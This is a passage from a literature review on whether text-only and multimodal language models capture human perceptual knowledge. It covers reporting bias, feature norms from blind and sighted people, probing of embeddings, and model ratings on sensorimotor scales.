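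Riordan and Jones (2011), in *Redundancy in Perceptual and Linguistic Experience*, tested how much information perception and language share. They compared how well three feature-based representations and nine models based on text statistics sorted words into meaningful groups. Several of the text models did about as well as the feature-based representations. When trained on speech addressed to children, the same models also accounted for what children know about words as well as sensorimotor features did. Riordan and Jones concluded that perception and language carry much of the same information about categories, so a learner could get it from either.

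The test suits text models because knowing what kind of thing each word names is mostly enough to sort words into groups. Riordan and Jones also found that the two kinds of model used complementary cues, and they recommend studying how people combine the sources instead of treating them as competing.

### What writers leave out

Text is an imperfect guide to features because how often people write about a property doesn't match how often things have it. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call this mismatch reporting bias and measured it in about a trillion words of web text. Phrases such as "my head" and "her head" occurred 400 times as often as the same phrases with "spleen", although nearly everyone has a spleen. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000. Writers mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle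 crashes, but in the United States in 2006 motorcycles crashed about once every 122,000 miles and planes about once every 80 million.

People leave out what they expect their readers to know already. They are more likely to mention a pencil's colour when it is blue than when it is yellow, at least in America, where pencils are usually yellow. *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors* (Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis, 2019) reports the same pattern for animals in 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of 30 animals, the colour speakers mentioned most often was not the typical one. "White elephant", for example, was more common than "gray elephant", no doubt partly because it is an idiom. Only a quarter of colour descriptions gave the animal's typical colour.

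Feature norms can contain typical colours that are scarce in ordinary text. Writers mention an elephant's colour to distinguish it from other elephants, so they have little reason to write "grey". Participants in a listing study have to describe elephants in general, and "grey" is an obvious feature to list.

Obvious facts still get into text indirectly. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs, and that "The tree had no branches" would be odd to write if trees didn't usually have branches. Colour names such as "lemon yellow" and "canary yellow" also make sense only if lemons and canaries are typically yellow. The bias also varies with the kind of text, since an encyclopaedia or a picture book for toddlers will state things that a novelist wouldn't.

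Whether a model can use these clues seems to depend on its size and training. Shwartz and Choi (2020) found in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* that the language models of the time estimated the plausibility of common but unmentioned things better than raw counts did, but they also overestimated very rare things, which made that part of the bias worse. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* that smaller models sometimes still answer "green" for bananas, while GPT-4 gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and reporting bias no longer looks like a serious obstacle to large models for the typical colours of well-known things, though it probably still matters for things that few people write about.

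### Feature lists from people born blind

People blind from birth have to learn about colour without seeing it, so researchers have studied what they know about it to find out how much language can teach. Because blind people can also touch, hear, smell and taste, their knowledge shows what people can learn about appearance without sight, rather than what a model can learn from text alone.

*BLIND* (Lenci, Baroni and colleagues, 2013) collected feature norms from 22 Italians who were born blind and 26 sighted Italians of similar age and education. They heard 50 nouns and 20 verbs and had up to a minute to describe each aloud. Of the concept–feature pairs that at least five blind participants produced, 74% also came from at least five sighted participants. For these shared pairs, the number of people who gave each feature correlated at .74 between the groups. The correlation was higher, at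 .84, between the sighted participants and the Italian teenagers in Kremer and Baroni's study, although that comparison covered far fewer pairs.

As one would expect, properties that people can perceive directly, such as colour, shape and taste, made up more of the sighted participants' features (10.4%) than of the blind participants' (6.7%). Blind participants gave more features about events and about their own opinion of the thing. Category labels made up about 11% of features in both groups, and the groups hardly differed on abstract nouns such as "freedom". *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted Individuals* describes a later study in which blind people also listed fewer perceptual features, specifically for animals.

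So most of what sighted people write in these lists doesn't depend on sight, which counts against treating a feature list as a record of what the participant has seen. But it doesn't show that language alone is enough to learn these features, because blind participants can also learn about objects through touch and taste, for example by peeling a banana or eating a cherry.

Knowing a feature also doesn't guarantee that a person will use it. Lenci and colleagues describe an experiment by Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill in which people heard the names of fruits and vegetables and chose the odd one out. Colour affected how sighted people grouped them but did not appear to affect how blind people did, even those who knew the colours well. Connolly and colleagues suggested that colour knowledge from language is "merely stipulated", meaning that a person can report it but it doesn't organise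 the concept. A text-only model could similarly associate "yellow" with both lemon and canary without treating them as any more similar.

### Remembered descriptions or inference?

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) studied how blind people learn what animals look like. Twenty people born blind and 20 sighted people sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles, by one aspect of appearance at a time. The researchers compared the groups' piles with each other and with the animals' evolutionary relationships. They also measured how easy each aspect was to describe, using an index that is higher when sighted people need fewer words to describe their piles and agree on which words to use.

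| Aspect | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description | Correlation with evolutionary relationships, sighted | Correlation with evolutionary relationships, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | .81 | .11 | .45 | .50 |
| Skin texture | .77 | .17 | .48 | .56 |
| Colour | .35 | .47 | .03 | .21 |

Blind people agreed with the sighted group least about colour and most about shape. If they mainly remembered what sighted people had told them, they should have agreed most about colour, which is the easiest to describe. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is and where it lives. This works fairly well for shape and texture but badly for colour, because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

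The mistakes fit this explanation. When asked whether animals had skin, scales, feathers or fur, half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, and 30% said the same of elephants. This is a sensible guess, because most land mammals do have fur. 55% of blind participants said that sharks have scales, compared with 20% of sighted participants. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily. Most sighted people picked the parrot as the odd one out in shape from the names parrot, ostrich and giraffe, while most blind people picked the giraffe.

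In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019) objected that blind people might not need to infer all this, because text statistics already contain much of it. They took word embeddings, which have no built-in mechanism for inference, and calculated how close the animals' names were to each other and to words such as "skin" and "feathers". These similarities correlated with how people had sorted the animals by shape, texture and colour, though much less for colour than for shape. The embeddings also predicted skin type well above chance and partly recovered the animals' evolutionary relationships. So even if blind people reason from an animal's category, they could have learned the categories from language.

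Kim and colleagues replied in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* (2019). They agree that language is probably a key source of knowledge about appearance, but do not agree that people learn from it by tracking word contexts. Blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than with the embeddings on every aspect of appearance. The embeddings also produced mistakes that people never make, such as giving goldfish feathers, which anyone who knows that a goldfish is a fish can rule out.

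Ostarek and colleagues disputed a different step. People can easily describe an animal's colour but may not do so, and the subtitles suggest that they mostly mention untypical colours. Blind people would then disagree with sighted people about colour even if they learned about it entirely from descriptions. Ostarek and colleagues also argued that knowledge of categories itself probably comes from language, so they saw no reason to rank inference above description.

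The subtitle counts seriously weaken the argument from colour. The mistakes are better evidence for inference, but they only count against the idea that people remember individual descriptions. A learner that relied on shared contexts could also conclude that hippos have fur, because people write about hippos in similar contexts to other large mammals. The goldfish mistake is more informative because it crosses a category boundary, but it came from simple embeddings, and a better text model might not make it. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because both think that language supplies most of the information.

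Some independent evidence suggests that blind people rely more on word statistics than sighted people do. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words in natural language* reanalysed data from a task in which people decide whether a string of letters is a word. Blind participants were quicker than sighted ones for words with many close neighbours in a text model. But the task only tested word recognition, which is very different from working out what a hippo's skin looks like.

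### Questions that a remembered fact can't answer

Asking about things that people seldom describe is a better way to separate inference from memory. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* describes a 2021 study in which Kim and other researchers asked blind and sighted people how likely two objects of the same kind are to be the same colour. Both groups gave similar answers, for example that two fire trucks are more likely to match than two pairs of trousers. They agreed less about which colour things are, but blind participants could still give coherent reasons for wrong answers. Some thought, for example, that polar bears were black to absorb heat.

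Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and painkillers. Having many colours would help the first object in each of these pairs do its job, but not the second. Both blind and sighted participants estimated more colours for the first kind of object, and their estimates closely followed other people's ratings of how useful colours would be (correlations of .82 for blind and .84 for sighted participants).

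GPT-4 also gave more colours to the objects that needed more. Its estimates correlated at about .50 with those of individual blind and sighted participants. By comparison, blind individuals' estimates correlated at .59 on average with those of a separate sighted group, and sighted individuals' at .72. On the difference within each pair, GPT-4 agreed fairly well with blind people (.60) but not reliably with sighted people (.23). This may be because sighted people were partly remembering particular books and manuals.

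Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 reasons about what designers intend or draws on memory of an enormous amount of text. GPT-4's explanations can't settle this. In its explanation for the manual, it wrote "Most I've seen usually have a base color", which can't be literally true of a model that only reads text.

They describe the model as trained exclusively on text, but OpenAI built GPT-4 to accept images as well, so even a version that takes only text as input may have learned from pictures.

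### Colour in language models

Researchers had earlier looked for traces of colour perception in models much smaller than these. In the best-known study, *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared the arrangement of colour words in the representations of text-only models such as BERT with the arrangement of the same colours in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look. The two arrangements corresponded better than chance, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

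This was good early evidence that text contains some of the structure of colour perception. But the correspondence was partial and concerned relations between colour words. A model can place red closer to orange than to green without having any information about which things are red. To use feature overlap, a model needs information about the colours of things, because it can link lemon and canary by colour only if it links each to yellow.

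In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) later used larger models and extended the approach beyond colour to other senses. They also asked models to choose names for colours given as hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that web designers use. Many web pages list these codes beside colour names, so this is partly another case of learning from direct statements.

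Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss, in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, tested GPT-4 on the links between colours and concepts, which matter more for feature overlap. Its ratings correlated strongly with people's. However, the researchers treat GPT-4 as a model that may have learned from both language and images, so the result can't show what it would have learned from text alone.

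### Grounding at second hand

All of this information originally came from perception. Someone tasted a lemon and wrote that it was sour, and someone saw a dunnock and called it a bird. One could therefore reply to Harnad that a text-only model's knowledge *is* grounded, indirectly, through the people who wrote the text.

If lemons were sweet, people would have written different things about them, and a model trained on their writing would give different answers. The match between the model's answers and real lemons is therefore no accident. People also rely on what others have perceived. For example, few of us have seen a spleen, but we are right to believe we have one.

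But people who learn from others already have some words that they can connect to experience, as in Harnad's zebra example. A blind person who hears that bears have fur has probably felt fur when stroking a dog. Kim and colleagues discuss a similar point from John Locke, who thought a blind person could learn a statue's shape from a description, but not its colour, because blind people know shapes by touch. A text-only model has no touch or other sense to rely on. The studies of blind people show that Locke underestimated how much a person can learn about colour from language, but everyone in those studies had other senses to build on. Trott likewise warns against treating blind people and language models as comparable.

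A text-only model's knowledge also depends on what people write about lemons or elephants, which may not match the things themselves. If writers mostly mention white elephants, the model can't look at an elephant to check. It can only compare texts, which wouldn't reveal a mistake that nearly all writers share. Trott makes the related point that several sources of information give stability, because one can make up for another that fails.

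The reply also seems to imply that an encyclopaedia has grounded knowledge of lemons, since the book depends on human perception just as a model does. We wouldn't normally say that about a book. A defender could answer that a model, unlike a book, can apply the information to new questions. That is true, but this ability doesn't change how the information connects to taste or sight.

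## Can people's features be read out of a model's internal representations?

A model can train on thousands of sentences about yellow canaries without storing the colour in a recoverable form. Researchers test whether a feature is recoverable with probes, which use a word's embedding to predict whether people attribute the feature to the thing the word names. If a probe succeeds on words it wasn't trained on, the embedding contains the feature or something that tends to go with it.

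### How to probe for a feature

To probe for "has wings", a researcher would:

1. Freeze the model, so that the experiment doesn't change anything it learned in training.
2. Run the name of each concept through the model and save the numbers it computes, which gives one embedding per concept.
3. Use feature norms to label each concept 1 if it has wings and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Train a classifier on most of the concepts. The usual choice is logistic regression, which multiplies every number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Every other feature gets its own classifier.
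5. Test the classifier on the concepts left out of training.
6. Compare its score with a control.

Researchers keep the classifier simple because a powerful one might work out the answer from indirect evidence. Testing on new concepts matters because an embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers and only a few concepts have any given feature, so even a simple classifier can memorise the right answers. This effect can be large. The program in *Feature2Vec* (Derby, Miller and Devereux, 2019) recovered 91% of the McRae features for concepts it had trained on, but only 35% for new ones.

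Suppose 12 of 100 test concepts have wings: ten birds, a bat and an aeroplane. A probe that always answers "no" would be right 88% of the time, so researchers usually report F1 instead of accuracy. F1 combines precision, the percentage of the probe's "yes" answers that are correct, with recall, the percentage of winged things that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The probe that always answers "no" scores 0. A probe that answers "yes" to the ten birds and nothing else has a precision of 100, a recall of 83 and an F1 of 91. It would look like an excellent probe for wings, although it only detects birds.

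*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard control, which is to give each word a random label and train a second probe on those labels. The second probe can succeed only by memorising words. Subtracting its score from the original probe's score gives the original probe's selectivity. When all the test words are new, memorising doesn't help, so the control mainly shows what score to expect by chance, and it doesn't help rule out the bird detector.

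### Early results with text embeddings

Făgărășan, Vecchi and Clark (2015), in *From distributional semantics to feature norms*, predicted whole feature lists at once. They used 400 McRae concepts to learn a linear mapping from text embeddings to production frequencies (how many people listed each feature), then applied it to the other 138. The concept's real feature list was among the 20 closest to the predicted one for 44% to 50% of these, depending on the embeddings, compared with about 4% by chance. The real list was the closest of all for fewer than 4%.

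Most of the mistakes were about details. The predicted list for *sparrow* began with "a bird", "flies" and "has feathers", but the mapping placed *jar* closest to bucket and strainer. It placed *seaweed* among shrimp, perch and trout, with "swims" as one of its top features. For *love*, the top features were "an animal", "made of metal" and "is sharp", because the mapping could only predict features that people had listed for concrete things.

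For a new word, the program has only information from text, although the paper's subtitle describes this as "grounding semantic models in human perceptual data". The predicted features also had a correlation of .71 with people's similarity judgments, slightly lower than the .75 for the original embeddings.

According to Derby and colleagues, Rubinstein and colleagues found in 2015 that text embeddings predict category features, such as "is a fruit" for *apple*, more accurately than properties such as "is red" and "is round". To look for a similar pattern, Lucy and Gauthier (2017), in *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*, fit a separate logistic regression for each of 775 CSLB features. With two of their three sets of embeddings, category and functional features were easier to recover than perceptual ones, and the median scores probably differed by between 7 and 24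 points. With the third set, the difference was not reliable.

Scores varied a lot within each type of feature. Among visual features, "has legs", "has an engine" and "has whiskers" scored well, while "is triangular", "has a string" and "is curved" scored badly. Category seems a likely explanation, since most things with whiskers are furry animals, while things as different as bananas and boomerangs are curved. If so, perceptual features are hard for text embeddings mainly when they are shared across categories, not because they are perceptual. But "has a shell" also scored well, although both turtles and walnuts have shells, so category may not be the whole explanation.

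Gaps in the norms may also have lowered some scores. Lucy and Gauthier found that features that were hard to recover from one set of embeddings were usually hard to recover from another (the scores had a correlation of .83). They point out that this could be because text lacks the information or because participants failed to list the feature for many things that have it.

### Probing models trained on text, images or both

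In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) dealt with the gaps and tested newer models. They started with the McRae features, dropped those that applied to fewer than five concepts and merged near-duplicates such as "used by soldiers" and "used by the army". This left 278 features, which they paired with the 1,854 objects in the THINGS database.

GPT-4o then labeled each of the roughly 515,000 pairs by judging whether the feature was "a common trait" of the concept. Each prompt included a short definition so that the model would pick the right sense of the word. The labeling cost $128. The number of concepts with "tastes good" rose from 28 to 335, and the number with "lays eggs" from 39 to 83, partly because the new set, called McRae×THINGS, has more than three times as many concepts.

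The researchers checked ten features and found that GPT-4o had answered "yes" for 94% to 100% of the pairs that people had listed. This check can't detect false positives, since a model that answered "yes" to everything would score 100%. The probes also partly predict GPT-4o's answers instead of people's, which should, if anything, help the language models.

For text models such as Gemma, a small open model from Google, Oneata and colleagues averaged a word's representation over ten sentences containing it. Image models received photographs of the object without its name. The mixed models had trained on images paired with text, usually captions. The table shows F1 minus the score expected from random guessing. It also shows results for 155 concepts from Binder's ratings, where the score is the typical error on a seven-point scale.

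| Model | Training data | F1 above chance, McRae×THINGS | Error, Binder ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Text | 39.1 | .89 |
| DeBERTa v3 | Text | 45.5 | .68 |
| Gemma | Text | 49.8 | .67 |
| ViT-MAE | Images | 35.6 | .94 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 44.5 | .80 |
| Swin-V2 | Images | 47.0 | .74 |
| CLIP, image part | Images and text | 48.4 | .74 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 50.1 | .71 |
| CLIP, text part | Images and text | 43.0 | .81 |
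| SigLIP before any training | None | 15.4 | 1.43 |

Gemma's representations yielded far more feature information than GloVe's, so results from older embeddings underestimate how much a text-only model can contain. Gemma also scored within a third of a point of the best mixed model. Swin-V2 and DINOv2, which were trained without text, did about as well as DeBERTa.

Oneata and colleagues divided the features into ten types and found that category, motion and taste features were the easiest to recover. The image models, especially those also trained on text, generally beat the older text embeddings and, to some extent, the language models. This held even for functional and encyclopedic features, though one might expect image models to do well on colour and shape and badly on what things are for.

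This was not true of every feature. For "is dangerous", Gemma scored 51.0 and Swin-V2 38.7. Their scores were much closer on "has 4 legs" (75.7 and 78.5), "made of wood" (49.7 and 46.1) and "tastes sweet" (71.8 and 72.9).

A probe can predict sweetness from Swin-V2's representations, even though the model has no taste data, because nearly all sweet things are food, and food is easy to recognise in a photograph. Similarly, things with the same use often look alike. The photographs also show objects in their usual surroundings, which can cause errors. With two of the image models, the probe labelled a tablecloth as having four legs, presumably because there was a table under it.

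Training on text and training on images both provided enough information to predict many of the same features, which makes feature norms look like a poor test of sensory grounding. Gemma should have done much worse than the image models if the norms mainly recorded sensory experience that text lacks, and much better if they mainly recorded facts that people learn from language.

The comparison depends heavily on how researchers extract the embeddings, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the information. Gemma scored only 18.8 when Oneata and colleagues used the input representation of the word on its own, partly because Gemma splits a word differently when there is no space in front of it. The score rose to 49.8 when they put words in sentences and took embeddings from later layers, using only the last piece of each word.

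GPT-4o wrote the sentences and might have included the answers in them, for example by mentioning that a lemon is sour. In one test, the researchers told GPT-4o to avoid the features it had assigned to each concept. The score fell only from 44.4 to 43.8, so such hints can't explain much of the result.

### Does training on images improve the representation of words?

Bavaresco and Fernández (2025), in *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about mixed models. They compared models with people's ratings on the same 48 attributes that Fernandino and Conant used in their priming experiment. They calculated the distance between each pair of 320 nouns in a model's representations and in the ratings, then correlated the two sets of distances, rather than training probes.

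The correlation was .53 for BERT, a text-only model, and .52 for SimCSE, a version of BERT trained further on a million Wikipedia sentences. It was .45 for MCSE, which was trained on the same sentences plus 83,000 captioned images, and .03 for CLAP, which started from BERT and was then trained on captioned sound clips.

The pattern was similar for brain scans of 36 people who read the same nouns. BERT's distances correlated at .23 with those in the scans, compared with .27 for the ratings. After the researchers controlled for SimCSE, MCSE explained nothing more.

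The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different parts of the mixed models. Bavaresco and Fernández gave these models words, while most of the high scores in the other study came from giving them photographs. When Oneata and colleagues tested the part of CLIP that processes text, it scored lower than both DeBERTa and Gemma. A photograph of a lemon contains plenty of information about lemons, so high scores from photographs don't show that training on them improves a model's representation of the word "lemon".

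The measures also differ in that a distance between two embeddings depends on all their numbers, while a probe can use only a few. In the invented counts for lemon and canary, the shared colour hardly raised the cosine, but a probe could have recovered "yellow" directly from its column. So a mixed model could contain more recoverable information about colour without its distances becoming more humanlike.

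The choice of words probably contributed too. Half of the 320 nouns were events, such as "growling", which are harder to photograph than objects. In the brain data, the advantage of text-only models was clear for events but much smaller for objects. But text-only models came first on Binder's attributes in both studies, including that of Oneata and colleagues, which used only objects. This may be because the attributes include time, causes and emotions, which photographs don't show very directly.

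Neither study rules out that images can improve word representations. Bavaresco and Fernández chose small, similar models to make the comparison fair, and 83,000 images is very few compared with the billions of image–text pairs used to train SigLIP.

### Predicting sensorimotor ratings

Probes can also predict ratings, which avoid the gaps found in feature lists. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) trained small neural networks to predict all 11 Lancaster ratings from Word2Vec, GloVe or BERT embeddings. They kept 15% of the 34,110 words and phrases for the final test. With ratings rescaled from 0 to 1, always guessing the average gave a mean squared error of .028, and the networks reduced this to .016 or .017. On the original scale from 0 to 5, the typical error fell from about .8 to .6 of a point.

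Errors were smallest for taste and smell, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that text captures these senses well. But the small errors are weak evidence for this, because most words have low ratings for taste and smell. A program that gave every word a low score would be nearly right. A fairer test would measure how much the network improves on guessing the average rating for each sense.

The BERT-based network also made predictions for invented words, such as a strong link between "crilollering" and hearing. When 281 students chose which invented words best fitted each sense or body part, their choices correlated with the network's predictions for 6 of the 11 scales, most strongly for sensations inside the body (.73). Since nobody uses these words, the predictions must come from their spelling. The network may have learned, for example, that words ending in "-ness" often name feelings. Some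 of its success with real words could also come from such clues rather than from information about what the words refer to.

In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) examined where in a model this kind of information is easiest to recover. Language models process text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new representation of every word. The researchers probed every layer of ten models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, for 58 measures, including the Lancaster ratings, word frequency and emotional tone.

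Word frequency was easiest to recover in earlier layers, while concreteness and emotional tone peaked later. The best layer was never the last one, perhaps because the last layer is specialised for predicting words. Similarly, Oneata and colleagues got their best score with Gemma by averaging the later half of its layers. Presenting words in sentences rather than alone also improved the results for every measure. Studies that use only the final layer, or words without context, will tend to underestimate what a model contains.

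Tikhomirova and Wulff report selectivity scores, which are a probe's score minus the score of a probe trained on shuffled ratings. The probes trained on shuffled ratings did worse than guessing the average, so their scores were negative. Subtracting them made the selectivity scores higher than the share of variation explained by the probes trained on the actual ratings.

### Detecting birds instead of wings

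Category membership is a bigger problem for probes of listed features than any of these details. Oneata and colleagues found that features were easier to recover when most of the things that have them belong to one broad category. This correlation was between .49 and .59 for all but one of the trained models. They acknowledge that their probes may have learned a closely related property instead of the feature.

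People can reasonably infer that something has wings from the fact that it is a bird, but they do this by knowing that birds have wings. In a probing study, the classifier learns that connection from the labels, so the model only has to represent birds differently from other things. If the researcher labelled all birds as having wheels, the classifier would learn that just as easily.

In *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018) tried to control for category by choosing better negative examples. They started with the CSLB norms and added things that clearly lack a feature, but at first most of these came from distant categories. The negative examples for "has wheels" were foods, animals and plants, so a probe could succeed by recognising vehicles. To make the test harder, they looked for words with embeddings close to those of wheeled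 things and asked crowd workers whether each thing named had wheels.

Their probes, trained on Word2Vec embeddings, correctly rejected *sled* and *skidoo* and accepted *unicycle* and *ambulance*. They also classified a rhinoceros as dangerous but not a giraffe or a zebra. These examples suggest that the embeddings contain more than broad categories, but the overall scores give a more mixed picture. If a share p of the test words has a feature, always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 100 × 2p ÷ (1 + p). This makes it possible to calculate a simple baseline for each feature:

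| Feature | Words with the feature | Words without it | Always "yes" | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is dangerous (crowd-checked words) | 131 | 84 | 76 | 86 |
| Is found in seas (crowd-checked words) | 47 | 28 | 77 | 94 |
| Has wheels | 79 | 349 | 31 | 96 |
| Made of wood | 87 | 282 | 38 | 84 |
| Is yellow | 24 | 68 | 41 | 47 |

"Is found in seas" is the most convincing result, because many of its negative examples were other animals, including freshwater fish. The score for "is dangerous" is less impressive than it looks. Sommerauer and Fokkens discount the score for "made of wood" because many of its negative examples were animals and food. "Is yellow" barely beat the baseline with logistic regression, although a small neural network reached 64. That is a poor result for the kind of feature that links lemons with canaries, but it comes from old embeddings and only 92 words.

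In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) offers stricter tests, developed for claims that language models contain maps and timelines. Earlier researchers had trained probes to predict the locations of places and the death years of historical figures from the representations of Llama-2, a language model from Meta. Barenholtz repeated this with older embeddings such as GloVe, averaging the embeddings of the words in each name. Probes on these embeddings explained 50% to 59% of the variation in location and 42% to 57% in year of death. Probes on Llama-2 did considerably better, but mostly by getting the country or century right. Within a country or century, none of the probes ordered the items well.

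The same approach would work for feature norms:

- **Compare the probe with a category baseline.** Give a second program only each concept's category and let it predict how common the feature is in that category. A probe for "flies" should do better than a program that has only the fact that something is a bird.
- **Test within a category.** Among birds, a probe for "flies" has to separate robins from penguins. This can't work for "has wings", since all birds have them, but it could work among insects or toys.
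- **Leave out a whole category.** Train the probe for wings on animals and test it on aeroplanes. Success would suggest that the model represents something that winged things share beyond being animals, although both also fly, so the probe might be detecting flight.

Even a probe that passes these tests could be relying on word associations. "Wing" occurs near both "robin" and "aeroplane" in text, and older embeddings such as GloVe would reflect that. Barenholtz therefore recommends using older embeddings as a standard comparison, to show how much a language model adds. This helps test whether the model has learned something beyond patterns of word use. The comparison is less relevant to whether a text-only model contains feature information at all, because word associations could be one source of that information.

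### Information the model may not use

A probe can also recover information that the model doesn't use, like the features in the spreadsheet of the program that only counted words. Tikhomirova and Wulff say of their own results that a feature that is easy to decode need not influence the text a model writes.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that a probe's score can fail to track how much a model's predictions depend on the directions the probe uses. At 19 points during the training of two small language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, they measured how sensitive next-word prediction was to changes along those directions and compared this with a control. For broad classes of noun, the sensitivity peaked early and then declined, although it stayed above the control. The probe's score rose and then levelled off.

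The models may still have been using noun classes, and predicting the next word is a different task from judging which things are alike. But the result shows that a probe's score is a poor measure of how much a model depends on what the probe finds. If a probe recovers "yellow" for both lemon and canary, the model may still compare the two without using their colour.

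## Do language models rate and list features as people do?

Researchers have given language models the same two tasks they give people: rating words on named dimensions, such as taste, and listing features without being given any dimensions. These tasks show what a model writes about a word such as "lemon", which a successful probe doesn't. Recent models' ratings are fairly close to people's, but for abstract words such as "justice" the models list a very different mix of properties.

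### Ratings of emotions, senses and actions

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They used the 11 Lancaster scales, which cover the senses and actions with parts of the body, and seven scales from the Glasgow Norms, such as valence (how good or bad something is), arousal (how exciting it is) and imageability (how easy it is to imagine).

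At first, ChatGPT answered the Lancaster questions by saying that it had no body, so the researchers changed the question from how much "you" experience something to how much "human beings" do. This makes the task a prediction about people, so a good score shows only that the model has information about human experience.

The table gives correlations between people's average ratings and those of the OpenAI models. Some of the figures come from the 2023 preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*

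| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | .90 | .93 |
| Arousal | .64 | .64 |
| Imageability | .26 | .91 |
| Vision | .27 | .76 |
| Foot and leg actions | .38 | .58 |
| Median of the seven Glasgow scales | .64 | .77 |
| Median of the 11 Lancaster scales | .35 | .57 |

Xu and colleagues also checked whether a single run of a model agreed with individual participants as well as the participants agreed with each other. The model's agreement was not reliably lower in 16 of 28 comparisons on the Glasgow scales, 4 of 24 on the Lancaster sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the Lancaster action scales. GPT-4 accounted for 13 of these 22 cases. The Lancaster comparisons used far fewer pairs of participants, which makes a difference harder to detect, so the models' real decline from the Glasgow to the Lancaster scales may be steeper than these counts suggest.

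When the researchers compared how the ratings arranged words relative to each other, the OpenAI models did only slightly worse on the senses than on the Glasgow scales, but much worse on actions. The Google models did about equally badly on the senses and actions.

The weakness on actions may come partly from the question raters were asked. GPT-4's ratings for hand and arm actions correlated at .66 with people's, but its ratings on a separate set of norms about grasping reached .88. People's answers about whether they can grasp a thing are probably easier to predict than their answers about how much they experience it through their arms.

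These 2023 models are several generations old. The researchers later found that the newer DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger GPT models generally matched people more closely, though GPT-4o gave higher ratings than people for hearing, touch and sensations inside the body.

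### Did training on images help?

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained only on text. Xu and colleagues expected images to help most on scales closely related to vision, such as imageability. To test this, they measured how strongly people's ratings on each scale correlated with their ratings for vision. The strength of that correlation explained 70% of the variation in improvement across scales between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 26% between PaLM 2 and Gemini.

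This is consistent with a benefit from images, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways. GPT-4 improved a lot on vision and imageability, where GPT-3.5 had been very weak, but a better model trained without images might have improved there too. DeepSeek-V3 is such a model.

Later comparisons give little support to the idea that image training was responsible. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, tested eight models on seven Glasgow scales and the six Lancaster scales for the senses. Like Xu and colleagues, they found that the models agreed less well with people on the sensory scales, but models that accept images did no better on vision than the others. *The Grounding Gap* used a different set of ratings to compare two sizes of the Qwen3 model with versions that also handle images. The text-only version agreed better with people at both sizes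 (.703 against .517 for the larger pair). The versions may differ in more than their image training, so none of these comparisons isolates its effect.

### Low ratings and missing knowledge

In the Lancaster norms, people gave "lemon" an average of 4.45 out of 5 for taste. Conde and colleagues got 4.49 from GPT-4o and 0.01 from Gemma-2-9B. Gemma probably does have some information about the taste of lemons, given how well probes recovered "tastes sweet" from a Gemma model.

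The wording may explain the difference. Conde and colleagues kept the original question, which asks how much "you" experience the thing, so a program that can't taste anything would be correct to give a rating near zero. Xu and colleagues had changed this wording because it produced unusable answers, and it could also have caused some of the low agreement in the later study.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested whether more training could improve the ratings. They used GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images but whose vision ratings initially had a correlation of −.08 with people's. They fine-tuned the model, continuing its training on a small set of examples, in this case human Lancaster ratings of 2,358 words. They then tested it on 1,572 other words.

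After fine-tuning, the correlation between the model's and people's arrangement of the test words rose from .19 to .72. On 7 of the 11 scales, the correlation with people's ratings was above .8. For "shouter", the original model gave fairly flat ratings, while the fine-tuned model gave high ratings for hearing and mouth actions, as people did.

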